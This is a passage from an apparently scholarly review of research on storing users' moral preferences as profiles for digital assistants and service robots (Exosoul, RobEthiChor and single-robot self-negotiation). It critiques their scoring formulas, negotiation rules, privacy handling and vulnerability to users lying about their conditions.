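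The trial tested whether the scenarios brought out the intended considerations, but not whether a person's thirteen answers predict a fourteenth. A stored profile has to support such predictions. Both questionnaires were also anonymous, so no participant received a profile that she could inspect, move or delete.

### From an answer to a disposition

Donati and colleagues (2026) supply the missing step with a formal model that turns answers into dispositions. They borrow the idea of a disposition from a philosophical account of properties, in which calling a glass fragile means that it would break if struck, and calling a person helpful means that she would help if someone needed it. In the model, a disposition links a situation and a set of possible actions to the action that the user tends to choose.

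Each scenario has a public part, which the user reads, and a hidden part, which the designer fills in. The designer first describes the context as a list of true-or-false features. For the fruit trees, these are private property, nobody watching, an access control (the gate), the access control not in operation, and a desirable object. The designer then gives each possible action four scores from 1 to 5. The scores cover the same considerations as the questionnaire, except that compliance with social norms replaces respect for the law and moves to third place.

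| | Others | Self | Social norms | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's scores for taking a fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Designer's scores for leaving it | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Reasons of a user who takes one | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a user says that she would take a fruit and gives the reasons in the bottom row. The model checks whether her reasons fit the action, using a measure called the Jaccard–Ruzicka index. For each consideration it takes the smaller of the two scores, the user's or the designer's, and adds these up. It does the same with the larger scores and divides the first total by the second:

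(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9 / 12 = 0.75

A result of 1 means that the two sets of scores are identical. The designer chooses a cut-off, which is 0.7 in this example, and the model stores nothing if the result is below it. Since 0.75 is higher, the answer counts as consistent, and the model stores a disposition that in a context with these features, this user tends to choose an action with scores (1, 4, 1, 3) over one with scores (5, 2, 5, 4). The record contains scores instead of the words "take a fruit" so that software can later compare it with quite different actions.

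The stored scores come from the designer. The model uses the user's own reasons only for the test and then discards them, so two people who take the fruit for somewhat different reasons end up with identical records if both pass. This is surprising, because the project adopted the four considerations to capture the reasons behind a choice.

The consistency test also excludes people it ought to include. Donati and colleagues describe a woman who would help the post-office clerk and scores her reasons as (5, 2, 2, 5). They expect her to behave similarly in similar situations. Elsewhere, they suggest (5, 2, 4, 1) as the designer's scores for helping. Comparing the two gives 10/16, or 0.625, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the model would discard her answer. Someone who leaves the fruit only because she is afraid of getting caught would fail by a wider margin, though her choice may be as firm as anyone's.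 Yet a bored user who says she would leave the fruit and then enters 4 for every reason scores 14/18, or 0.78, and passes.

An earlier version of the model, described in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024), left this test to a "moral oracle" that its designers had yet to specify. The oracle would reject anyone who refused to help the clerk but gave a high score to the consequences for others. Some sensible people would answer that way, for instance because they think a stranger handing out numbers would add to the confusion. The 2026 formula improves on the oracle because a computer can calculate it, but it too treats an unexpected reason as a mistake.

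### Coarse scores and loaded words

Donati and colleagues acknowledge that four scores may be too coarse, but argue that finer descriptions generalise less well. The more exactly a record captures why someone helped at the post office, the fewer other situations it fits. That trade-off is real, but with only four scores, even the researchers have to guess what the scores mean. They suppose that the woman at the post office gave a 5 to personal experience because she expects some gratification from helping, but it might equally be because she once worked behind a counter.

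"Consequences for others" is ambiguous too. In the designer's scores, taking the fruit gets a 1 and leaving it gets a 5, although the owner loses something when the fruit is taken. The number seems to measure consideration for others, and the 2024 version defined it as a positive effect on them. A user who reads the phrase literally will give scores that the model uses incorrectly.

The wording of the scenarios can also push people towards an answer. Donati and colleagues list "messy line" and "steal" among the biased expressions in the 2023 questionnaire. They changed "steal some" to "grab one" for their own example and call the change innocuous, since they collected no new answers. But the change does affect how far the earlier results carry over, because the 86 per cent who refused were refusing to steal, and some of them might well pick a single fruit from an unattended tree.

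The true-or-false features of a context are also crude, because a queue, for example, can be somewhat chaotic. Donati and colleagues suggest that fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, could improve the model. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous systems, but not yet to one person's dispositions.

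### Situations nobody asked about

If a new situation matches a stored one exactly, the software applies the stored disposition. This will seldom happen, because a complete questionnaire produces at most thirteen dispositions and everyday life is more varied. For other situations, Donati and colleagues list several options and leave the choice to designers or users. The software could do nothing or pick an action at random. It could also use the disposition from the most similar context, counting the features on which the two contexts differ, or the disposition whose set of actions has the most similar scores.

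In Donati and colleagues' own example, a digital assistant dealing with an automatic queue can either swap its user's place with that of the man in the wheelchair or do nothing. They score swapping as (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing as (4, 4, 2, 2). They do not say which earlier answer the assistant relies on, but their similarity measure can be used to work out what would happen with the answers described so far.

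| What the user said she would do | Similarity to swapping places | Similarity to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fruit | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Take a fruit | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Help the post-office clerk | 0.61 | 0.60 |

By this method, a user who would leave the fruit on the tree gives up her place to the man in the wheelchair, and a user who would take one keeps hers. Respect for somebody's garden seems a poor basis for deciding how a person treats a disabled stranger. The post-office answer looks much more relevant because it also concerns helping people in a queue, but its scores barely favour one choice over the other. A designer could make the software look for the most similar context first, which would probably favour the post office, but the assistant would then choose based on a difference of 0.01.

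A weakness of counting features is that it gives them all the same weight. Moving the fruit tree from private to public land changes one feature of the original case, and so does adding somebody watching. The first change matters more to a user who cares about property, and the second to one who is afraid of being seen. Donati and colleagues expect small changes to alter people's answers. They write that if fruit were also rotting on the ground, some people who had said no might say yes, because it would go to waste. Software without a feature for fallen fruit would treat the two cases as the same.

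The 2024 version generalised even more freely. It sorted scenarios into 16 categories according to which of the four considerations they put under pressure, and one answer was meant to cover every scenario in its category. The post-office scenario puts only the consequences for others under pressure. If a user stopped to help the clerk, her answer would also apply to every other scenario in that category, however much time or money helping might take.

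Adding or removing an option can also change a person's choice. Some people choose the apple when offered an apple, a peach or a pear, but choose the peach when there is no pear. Donati and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that preferences stay the same when the options change. However, two of the rules they suggest for new situations would apply a choice made from a smaller set of options to a larger one, or the reverse.

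Filling a gap from a cluster is riskier than filling it from a similar case, because a cluster attributes to the user what other people reported, while a similar case draws on something she said about herself. In the 2022 design, a new user whom the questionnaire places among the opportunists would begin with an opportunist's default profile, even though the grouping explains less than a tenth of the variation in behaviour. Her corrections would improve the profile, but only for questions that come up and only if she notices the error.

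Doing nothing when the profile has a gap can still affect other people. In the queue, it means that she keeps her place and the man in the wheelchair waits. A better approach would be to mark each entry as stated or inferred, and to ask the user before acting on an inferred one when other people are affected. The 2026 model could accommodate this because it leaves the decision rule open, but Donati and colleagues do not suggest it. They plan instead to use inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that would derive general rules from a user's stored dispositions. It would have thirteen examples per person, or fewer if the consistency test removes some.

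### What people say and what they do

Donati and colleagues compare their approach to a standard idea in decision theory, that a person's choices reveal her preferences. But a questionnaire records only what people say they would choose, and it is much easier to say you would hand in a wallet containing €1,000 than to do it.

The Exosoul researchers recognise that behaviour varies. A kind person in a stressful job may become cold or irritable, but they hold that she still has a kind disposition, just as a fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile. The comparison is fair, but it makes a stored disposition very hard to refute. If a user who said she was helpful keeps walking past people in need, the software can always attribute this to stress. To avoid such puzzles in the formal model, the researchers assume that the description of the context includes every condition that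 matters, but describing a fruit tree by five features falls far short of that. The model also assumes that people answer similar questions alike. Experiments that repeat the same moral question test this assumption.

In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti tried to get closer to real behaviour by having ten people play themselves in a role-playing game about online privacy. The game's eight scenarios involved phishing, public wi-fi and a concierge who needed help with his email. Players kept diaries and afterwards compared their decisions in the game with their own lives. The researchers gave this material to ChatGPT, along with texts on anthropology, and had it write a moral profile of each player in prose. A few days later the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, and the researchers had ChatGPT predict their answers from the profiles.

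The model predicted 81 per cent of the answers correctly. Its accuracy fell to 68 per cent without the anthropological material, and to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, with only the players' data and no information about the game. These percentages are based on 100 answers in all. Many of the questions probably had an obviously cautious answer, so a program that always predicted caution might also have done quite well. The model was also predicting what people said they would do rather than what they did.

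The game exposed some of the gap between what players said and what they did. Players who had described themselves as cautious took risks and recognised the discrepancy only later. One player, G05, knew the danger of sharing an email address but did so under pressure from the group, and afterwards called it a mistake. Another, G08, a self-described expert who had worked in law enforcement, answered that they would scan an unverified QR code outside a café. The model predicted only six out of ten of G08's answers.

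More accurate prediction can't settle whether a profile should describe what G05 tends to do or what G05 thinks is right. The first kind of profile would have the software share the address again, and the second would have it refuse. Exosoul's questionnaires ask people how they would act, and in 2023 Alfieri and colleagues said they were looking for inclinations, not rules of conduct. But someone who buys an exoskeleton may want it to hold her to a standard she often fails to meet. The 2026 model has no place to record whether a preference reflects her usual behavior or the standard she wants to meet.

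Prose profiles keep the reasons that numerical scores lose, and users can read them, but they also reveal far more. The players' material included past scams and one player's distrust of the police, which came from being let down. De Ninno and colleagues used an institutional account that prevented the provider from training on the data or keeping it after the session. That is a sensible precaution for storage on someone else's servers, but the players had to trust that it worked. The instructions to ChatGPT also fit poorly with the idea of a stored profile. ChatGPT was told to avoid describing fixed traits and to treat each player's conduct as a product of the situation, yet the researchers used the result to predict what the same people would say in new situations.

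### Neutrality between users

Exosoul serves whatever preferences its users have, including unkind ones. Donati and colleagues reply that the tool should be neutral between users' values, even opposed ones. They compare it to a free press, which is valuable whatever newspapers print. They accept that people's preferences can be biased or harmful, but argue that recording a preference is different from endorsing it or acting on it. Hard ethics would stop the software from doing anything unlawful, and stricter laws would leave less room for personal preferences of any kind.

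*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), by De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, proposes a barrier of that kind, a subsystem that enforces ethical requirements while a machine is running. It would help with the user who takes fruit from private land, since the assistant should presumably never act on that disposition. Unkind but lawful preferences would still get through. The comparison with the press is also weaker than it looks. Unlike a reader who can put down a newspaper she dislikes, the man in the wheelchair cannot opt out of the decision that Aurora's assistant makes about his place in the queue.

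The model isn't fully neutral between its users either. Donati and colleagues note that many communities accept picking a fruit from an unattended tree. Someone from such a community might give the reasons (1, 4, 5, 3) for taking one. These match the designer's scores except on social norms, where she has a 5 and the designer has a 1. Her result is 9/13, or 0.69, which is below the cut-off of 0.7, so the model rejects her answer as inconsistent because she and the designer disagree about what is normal. Donati and colleagues assume a single set of scores for simplicity and say that designers could use individual ones in practice. Her answer would then be accepted, but somebody would have to find out how each user sees each action before the questionnaire could begin.

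## RobEthiChor: choosing a profile by context and negotiating between two robots

Exosoul's models describe one user at a time and don't specify what happens when two users want the same thing. RobEthiChor, which Memon and colleagues designed for airport and hospital robots, handles this case by using finished profiles to decide which of two robots goes first.

### From the app to the active profile

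When the user meets her robot, she scans it with her phone to send it the profile stored in the app. She also ticks the conditions that apply to her that day, such as "injured", and scans her boarding card so the robot can track her flight. The app belongs to an imaginary company, but Memon and colleagues have published the software that receives the data. The software runs on ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software.

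The robot's ordinary controller breaks a goal, such as taking Alice to gate 11, into tasks, such as taking the lift, and breaks each task into actions, such as pressing the button. It works as it would on any other robot until the robot's sensors show that another robot needs the same lift, corridor or charging station. The controller then passes the contested task to RobEthiChor and, depending on the answer, either carries on or looks for another way to reach the gate. This separation should let a manufacturer add RobEthiChor to an existing robot without redesigning its controller.

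Three further components handle the ethical reasoning. The context manager gathers facts about the place and time from sensors and outside services, and stores the user's status. The ethics manager stores her profile. When the context manager detects a relevant change, such as arrival at a hospital, the ethics manager checks whether a different part of the profile now fits. If so, it sends the grades from that part to the negotiation manager, which uses only those grades as the active profile.

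Memon and colleagues give Alice these grades in their worked example:

| Condition | Alice's disposition: give precedence to | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured | Injured people | 3 | 4 |
| Boarding emergency | People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Travelling with a pet | People travelling with a pet | 2 | No grade |
| Reduced oxygen | People with serious medical conditions | No grade | 3 |

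### Who gets the lift

Each condition in a person's status activates the dispositions that concern it. The ethical impact of letting that person take the lift is the sum of the grades of the activated dispositions. When a robot receives an offer from another robot, it calculates the utility of the offer using its own user's grades:

utility = impact of the conditions the other user has disclosed − impact of its own user's full status

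The robot accepts if the utility is above zero and refuses if it is zero or below. The full definition also allows a grade to count negatively when a task goes against a disposition, but the lift example does not use this rule.

The robots take turns making offers. An offer names the contested task and discloses some of the sender's conditions, one in the first offer, two in the second and so on. A robot that has nothing left to disclose sends an empty offer and keeps listening. When both have run out of conditions, the negotiation ends without agreement and the robots apply a fallback rule such as first come, first served. The airport's rules or an emergency can override the negotiation at any point.

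At the lift, Alice's injury counts for 3 on her side. Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly, which counts for 2, so Alice's robot calculates 2 − 3 = −1 and refuses. It replies that Alice is injured, but Bob's robot also refuses because it has just learned that his gate has changed. Memon and colleagues give no grades for Bob in this example. Bob's robot then discloses that he is in an emergency as well as elderly. Alice's robot calculates (2 + 5) − 3 = 4 and accepts, so Bob takes the lift while Alice waits or her robot finds another.

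Memon and colleagues give 4 for Alice's own side at this step, so they get −2 for the first offer. The extra point appears to come from flight anxiety, a condition they include in Alice's offer but that has no disposition in their table of grades. With a 4, the second offer would have a utility of 3, and Bob would still get the lift.

The RobEthiChor paper also explains the first refusal by saying that Alice's profile puts self-care ahead of giving way to an elderly person. But the formula doesn't represent self-care, since Alice's 3 applies to anyone's injury.

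The order in which a robot discloses conditions affects its user's privacy. If Bob's robot had opened with the emergency, Alice's robot would have accepted immediately (5 − 3 = 2) and never learned that Bob was elderly. The robots are supposed to begin with the conditions their own users grade highest, since they cannot see the other user's grades. This works well only if the two users care about similar things.

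If no grade counts negatively, disclosing another condition cannot weaken an offer. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whose full claim is stronger by Alice's grades and whose is stronger by Bob's.

| | Bob's grades favour Bob | Bob's grades favour Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's grades favour Bob** | Bob goes first | The first sufficient offer wins |
| **Alice's grades favour Alice** | No agreement, so the fallback rule applies | Alice goes first |

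An attractive feature of this design is that users give way only because of their own values. Alice waits after a negotiation only if her own grades make Bob's claim stronger than hers. The drawback is that generous users will wait more often, while a user who gives a 5 to every condition she has and a 1 to everything else will seldom give way. Memon and colleagues accept that a robot will sometimes give up a resource because of its user's beliefs, and regard this as the purpose of the system. Their view is reasonable when both users have graded sincerely.

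In the top right-hand cell, the result can depend on which robot makes the first offer. Suppose Alice gives elderly people a 5 and injured people a 1, while Bob does the opposite. Both want to give way, but the lift goes to the user whose robot makes the first offer, because the other robot accepts it. The starting order never changed the result in Memon and colleagues' tests, but it could among real users.

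### Old grades and missing grades

Alice's 5 for emergencies may be out of date. Perhaps she filled in her profile years ago and has since met too many people who were late through their own fault. If her present view deserves a grade of *g*, the correct utility of Bob's second offer is 2 + *g* − 3, or *g* − 1. This is above zero for any grade from 2 to 5, so the stale 5 leads to the wrong decision only if her grade should now be 1. In that case the utility is zero and her robot should have refused. (If her own side counts as 4, a true grade of 2 would also change the decision.)

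An outdated status is more dangerous in this example. If Bob's flight is delayed and his robot misses the announcement, the robot will keep claiming an emergency that no longer exists. Without the emergency, Bob's claim is worth 2, and Alice should have gone first.

A robot gives no weight to a need that its user never graded. Suppose Alice meets an elderly man with reduced oxygen. In the hospital, her grades give his claim 2 + 3 = 5 against 4 for her injury, so her robot gives way. At the airport, she has no grade for serious medical conditions, so his claim is worth only 2 against her 3. Her robot refuses, and the man has told a stranger's robot about his health without benefiting from it. Medical conditions are probably missing from the airport list because the designers did not expect them to come up there, not because Alice thinks they matter less.

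Missing grades can also hurt the user herself. Alice's airport status includes crowd anxiety, but none of the five dispositions covers it, so it doesn't count in her favor.

A missing grade has the same effect as a deliberate zero, so the robot treats a user who was never asked like one who doesn't care. In Memon and colleagues' tests, the profiles also give people who need urgent diagnostic tests a 4 in the hospital and a 0 at the airport, where the 0 probably means "not applicable". It would be safer to store these meanings separately and to ask the user when somebody discloses a condition she has not graded. This would not require a new kind of robot, because RobEthiChor can already hand decisions back to its users.

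### What the robots disclose

Each robot keeps its user's profile private. It evaluates offers using its user's grades but never sends those grades to the other robot, which learns only the conditions in the offers and whether its own offers succeed. Both robots destroy the offers after the negotiation.

The replies still reveal something about the profile. After the negotiation at the lift, Bob's robot could infer that Alice thinks age and an emergency together outweigh her own claim, but age alone doesn't. A single exchange reveals very little, but an operator whose robots met Alice every week could gradually narrow down her grades if it kept the exchanges instead of destroying them.

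Status is less well protected, and much of it concerns health. Disclosing one condition at a time helps users whose robots agree early. But a negotiation fails only after both robots have sent every condition their users allowed them to share, so users whose negotiations fail disclose the most, even though the robots then apply a rule that needs none of this information.

Memon and colleagues treat security as outside the scope of their work, but they mention two techniques that could help. Secure multiparty computation lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. Since most outcomes depend on two comparisons, the robots could in principle make those comparisons securely without disclosing any conditions.

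### Tests with ten invented users

Memon and colleagues ran the software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots made for research. They wrote descriptions of ten imaginary people and gave each a status and a list of grades for an airport and for a hospital. They drew on 27 possible conditions and 17 dispositions, although they give the number of dispositions as 12 in their discussion of limitations. Each of the 45 possible pairs of people negotiated four times in each setting.

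| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Pairs that reached agreement | 35 of 45 | 33 of 45 |

The last row follows from the others because a pair always got the same result when it repeated a negotiation in the same setting. Each setting therefore provides 45 distinct cases. In 16 pairs, the outcome depended on the setting. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most.

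One of those pairs is a second Alice and Bob, whose grades differ from those in the lift example. This Alice is 29, pregnant and recovering from a leg injury. This Bob is 67, a retired teacher with some health problems, and English is not his first language. They reach no agreement at the airport, but in the hospital Alice goes first. The table shows the strength of their claims, assuming each condition activates the disposition that most obviously covers it. Prenatal care, for example, counts as a general medical need. The totals fit both published outcomes.

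| Whose grades | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's, airport | 13 | 10 |
| Bob's, airport | 9 | 14 |
| Alice's, hospital | 17 | 16 |
| Bob's, hospital | 14 | 13 |

At the airport, each user's grades give that user the stronger claim. In the hospital, Bob's grades give Alice the stronger claim by one point, so his robot gives way. With such a small margin, a slightly outdated grade could change the outcome. If Bob's stored grade for pregnant people is 3 but should now be 2, the claims are tied, so his robot should refuse and the fallback rule should decide.

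To win by that one point, Alice's robot has to disclose all five of her conditions: her injury, pregnancy, prenatal care, emotional distress and stress in crowds. Any four add up to at most 13, and Bob's robot would refuse. By then, Bob's robot would have disclosed at least four of his five conditions in return. Alice could keep her pregnancy and prenatal care out of the app, but her claim, as she grades it, would then fall from 17 to 10, and her robot would give way to Bob.

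The same example shows what can go wrong when a robot selects the wrong part of a profile. Suppose Bob's robot loads his hospital grades while he is at the airport. Alice's claim is then worth 11 and his is worth 7, because his hospital grades are 1 for elderly people and 0 for people with a tight flight schedule, while his airport grades are 4 and 3. His robot would let Alice go first even though he was rushing to catch a plane.

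Memon and colleagues attribute the 16 different outcomes to context and say that users' grades may differ between settings. But they also changed people's status between settings. Bob is rushing for a flight at the airport, whereas in the hospital he is injured and in distress. For Alice and Bob, the grades alone account for the difference, since they would still reach no agreement if they kept their airport grades under the hospital conditions. The count of 16 does not show how many of the other pairs' outcomes also differ because of grades alone.

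### What the answer key proves

Before running the tests, one researcher worked out by hand what should happen for every pair of robots in each setting, given their profiles and status. A second researcher checked the work independently. The robots' results matched the expected results in every case.

The match is good evidence that the software works as designed, meaning that the robots loaded the right grades, added them correctly, exchanged offers in the right order and stopped when they should. It can't show that the decisions were morally good, or even that they were what the users would have wanted, because the key was worked out from the same profiles. If the researchers had given Bob grades that misrepresented his views, the robots' decisions would still have matched the key.

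None of the profiles came from real users, and Memon and colleagues plan experiments to test whether people accept the system. Real profiles would probably be messier than invented ones. Some users would skip questions, and others would give nearly everything a 4, so many comparisons would end in ties or depend on who had ticked more conditions.

The agreement rate is also a poor measure of success because it depends on how similar the users' values are. Two users with identical grades would always agree unless their claims tied, while users with very different values would often disagree. Memon and colleagues suspect that the narrow 1-to-5 scale lowered the rate by keeping the totals close together. A wider scale would produce fewer ties, but users might struggle to choose between close grades for injured people, such as 63 and 67.

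The researchers also tested speed with randomly generated profiles of up to 300 dispositions. Profile size made little difference, but negotiations slowed as more conditions were true of the users, since each one can add another round of messages. With 100 dispositions and every condition true, a negotiation took 11.5 seconds on the robots and 6.25 seconds on an external computer. None of the ten invented people had more than eight conditions, so the slowdown is unlikely to matter in practice. When time is short, the robots could disclose several conditions at once, though this would reduce the privacy that gradual offers provide.

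### Is adding up grades a moral theory?

Memon and colleagues say that RobEthiChor does not force users to follow a particular ethical theory, but also that its utility function aligns with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Users choose their own grades, but the designers decided that grades should be added together, a moral assumption that users cannot change.

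RobEthiChor is only loosely comparable to utilitarianism. A utilitarian would ask how much each person stands to lose, and might let Bob go first because he would lose hours by missing his flight, while Alice would lose a minute by waiting. RobEthiChor adds up one user's grades for the categories that people belong to, without estimating either loss. It never combines Alice's totals with Bob's to find the best result for both.

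Adding up grades can also produce results that a user would reject. In the lift example, suppose that a younger man is about to miss his flight. His emergency is worth 5 and Alice's injury 3, so her robot gives way. If she also has her dog with her, travelling with a pet adds 2, the claims tie at 5, and her robot refuses. Alice may well think that a pet should matter only when people's claims are otherwise equal. She could lower the grade for pets to 1, but a few other small claims would together have the same effect.

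*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) points out that some reasons silence others instead of merely outweighing them, and that a system using weights might need infinite ones to represent this. RobEthiChor's grades stop at 5. Its emergency override partly addresses this by letting a robot ignore the negotiation when someone's life is in danger. But the override is built into the robot, so Alice cannot use it to say that a missed flight always matters more than a pet.

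The totals also depend on how the designers divide the list of dispositions. A disposition counts once, however many conditions activate it. In the tests, one disposition covers people with mobility, hearing or visual impairments, so a passenger who is both deaf and unable to walk gets no more points from it than one who is only deaf. But Alice gets points for her pregnancy and again for her prenatal care. Users may not notice this when they enter their grades, because each grade looks sensible by itself.

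Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, made the classic objection to adding up the importance of separate factors, which is that the importance of one can depend on which others are present. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of wholes worth more or less than the sum of their parts, such as a team of mediocre players that cooperates well and beats a team of brilliant individualists. At the airport, old age might matter little by itself but a great deal when the gate is far away.

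*A dilemma for reasons additivity* notes, in favor of the additive model, that it is intuitive and workable and fits the experience of being pulled between competing considerations. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, while conceding that this view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics.

RobEthiChor's designers could keep the additive formula and include dispositions for combinations. They come close to this when they describe Alice, in the lift example, as disposed to give precedence to elderly people in an emergency, although the formula treats age and emergency separately. But 17 dispositions can form 136 pairs, and few users would grade them all.

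Memon and colleagues present the grades as one possible way to encode moral preferences, "not the best and not the only possible one". They chose graded sentences because users can understand them and software can calculate with them, and they hope to replace them with a more structured language. This is a fair answer for research meant to show that robots can negotiate over ethical preferences at all. A product would need to do more, such as showing users a few cases like the one with the dog before accepting their grades. It would also help to state the assumption openly, as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) does by listing "additive moral worth" among the assumptions of its own system.

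### Simple descriptions of complicated places

RobEthiChor describes a context as a list of names and values, for example "location: airport" and "gate: 11". Memon and colleagues call this the simplest method and acknowledge that it works poorly for large amounts of data and for places inside other places. For example, an airport may contain a clinic, and the man with reduced oxygen might meet Alice outside its door. If the robot records the location only as "airport", her grade for serious medical conditions will not apply.

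Memon and colleagues add that this format has no room for information about the values themselves, such as when the robot learned that Bob's gate had changed or how sure it is that it has entered a hospital. Without these details, a robot has difficulty telling whether a fact is out of date. They leave to future work richer formats that can represent relationships between places and support inferences from them.

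They also hope to predict what a user would do in one context from her preferences in similar ones. This would help someone who has given grades for an airport but not for the railway station she has just entered. It would be risky for somebody like the retired teacher, who grades elderly people 4 in the airport and 1 in the hospital, because the robot would have to guess which of the two the station resembles. Averaging the grades would not solve the problem. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which examines how to combine moral judgements collected in simulations, shows that many methods can violate a very weak requirement: if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should too. It interprets this result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are merged.

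Without a prediction, if the user has expressed no preferences for the railway station, the robot has no grades for it and every claim is worth zero, including its own user's. Since the robot accepts only offers with a utility above zero, it will refuse them all and never agree to give way there.

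## One service robot holding the profiles of several users

In RobEthiChor, Alice and Bob each have a robot, so whoever gives way still reaches the gate, but later. Reichert and colleagues' 2026 framework covers a harder case, in which a robot is serving one person when another interrupts with a different request. The robot can pursue only one goal at a time, so whoever gives way loses the use of it, at least for a while.

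When a single robot represents both users, it uses what Reichert and colleagues call self-negotiation. It makes an offer on behalf of the person who interrupted, evaluates that offer using the grades of the person it is serving, and then swaps sides. The utility formula and the alternating offers are the same as between two robots, but the single robot needs the complete profile and status of both users.

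### Both sides of the argument

Their example features yet another Alice and Bob. Alice has a child and an urgent request, and Bob is elderly.

| Whose grades | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 7 | 2 |
| Bob's | 8 | 4 |

Bob's full claim has a utility of 2 − 7 = −5 under Alice's grades, so her side refuses it. Alice's full claim has a utility of 8 − 4 = 4 under Bob's grades, so his side accepts it and Alice gets the robot.

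Disclosing one condition at a time keeps some health data from a stranger's robot when two robots negotiate, but it protects nothing inside a single robot that already has every condition. That robot could calculate the four totals in the table and decide immediately. Disclosing in rounds may also leave some conditions out of the decision. Memon and colleagues' robots continue until they agree or have both disclosed everything, but the rule published for self-negotiation may end the exchange when one side runs out of conditions, even if the other still has some to disclose.

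The formula also leaves out how much of the current task is done. If Alice interrupts when Bob is ten metres from his destination, she wins by the same margin as at the start. Reichert and colleagues are considering a small handicap for the interrupting user, based on progress or on how willing the current user is to be interrupted. They want it to change the outcome only in close cases, so it would probably not help Bob, who is four points behind by his own grades. They also assume the robot can safely drop any task, which would not be true of a robot helping someone out of a chair.

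Three or more users raise a different difficulty. Reichert and colleagues suggest negotiating in pairs and combining the results, but the results may not combine. Suppose an elderly man, an injured woman and a father with a small child have these grades:

| Whose grades | Elderly people | Injured people | People with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly man's | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Injured woman's | 1 | 3 | 5 |
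| Father's | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The elderly man gives way to the injured woman, who gives way to the father, who gives way to the elderly man. Each pair agrees on who should go first, but no one comes first overall. Reichert and colleagues mention another awkward case, in which several people who interrupt agree on who should go first but the current user disagrees. They leave the rule for combining results to future work.

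### From arrival to deletion

The framework handles personal data with lifecycle nodes, a feature of ROS 2 that lets software components start and stop while the rest of the robot keeps running. The robot has two identical sets of components for user data. While the robot is idle, both sets are off and hold no data.

When Bob's mission begins, the first set starts and loads his profile, status and context. When Alice interrupts, the second set starts for her, and the robot waits until that set is ready before negotiating. Keeping the sets separate reduces the risk that the software mixes up the two users' data. After the decision, the robot shuts down the loser's set, which erases its contents. It keeps the winner's data until the mission ends and then erases it.

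Users learn less about each other with one robot than with two, because no condition has to leave the machine. Alice does not have to trust Bob's robot to destroy her offers. But both of them have to trust one operator with everything, and a break-in while the robot holds both profiles would expose two people's health and values. Shutting down the components erases only the robot's copy. If Alice entered her profile when she registered and does not have to enter it again next week, an app or a server has kept it.

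The three sources of a profile depend on memory to different degrees. Grades that a user states at registration only need to be stored. A user who starts with defaults has the designers' grades until she or the system changes them, and those changes have to be saved outside the robot. Learning from feedback is the hardest to reconcile with deletion, because the user who loses a decision is the most likely to object to it, and the robot erases that user's data first. If the system asked for feedback only at the end of a mission, it would come mostly from people who got what they wanted.

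Deletion also makes mistakes hard to investigate. Suppose Bob complains an hour later that the robot should have stayed with him. The robot may have loaded his airport grades in a hospital, or it may have correctly applied a grade he has forgotten giving, but nobody can tell which once the data is gone from the robot. The robot also keeps no record that Bob has already been interrupted once, so if he gets it back, the next person can interrupt him on the same terms. Reichert and colleagues would like a fleet to send another robot to the person who lost, but the fleet would then have to keep at least that person's request.

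Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) take almost the opposite approach in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They propose a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store time-stamped sensor readings, commands and decisions, ideally with reasons. They consider it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let investigators find out why it decided wrongly, but leaves open how much to record and how to keep the record private.

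The recorder in the draft standard has a fixed capacity and overwrites its oldest record when it is full. As a compromise, a service robot could keep the grades, conditions and totals behind each decision for a few days, without names, and then overwrite them. This would give Bob time to complain. Hospital staff could still easily work out which elderly man was using the robot at a quarter past ten, so access would need strict limits. Winfield and colleagues make most kinds of operational data optional, including camera images, sound, and decisions with their reasons, but the reasons matter far more than the images for self-negotiation.

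Users can also protect their privacy by withholding conditions, but this can weaken their claim to the robot. If Alice withholds both of hers, her claim is worth 0 under either profile, and Bob gets the robot because of his age.

### When Bob lies

Suppose Bob falsely ticks "ill" and "disabled" in the app. Alice's grades for these conditions add up to 7, so by her grades his full claim rises from 2 to 9, while hers is 7. He wins because she cares about ill and disabled people, and the lie would work less well on someone who cared less about them.

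The lie also has to change how Bob's side negotiates, because by his honest grades Alice's claim is worth 8 and his only 4. The lie raises the value of his claim by his own grades for illness and disability, so his side stops giving way if those grades total 4 or more.

If grades stop at 5, as in the two-robot system, no two of Bob's three claims are worth more than 7 to Alice, so he needs to disclose all three. If Bob interrupted Alice, he makes the first offer, and his third comes right after her second and last. Her side accepts, and he takes the robot from her. If Alice interrupted Bob, she may run out of conditions before he discloses his third claim, and the exchange may end without agreement. The fallback rule is first come, first served, so Bob, who had the robot first, presumably keeps it, and his lie benefits him in this case too.

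False grades are less powerful. Bob could give elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1, which would let him refuse Alice and keep a robot he already had. But he couldn't take one from her, because his claim would still be worth only 2 by her grades.

### Which claims the robot can check

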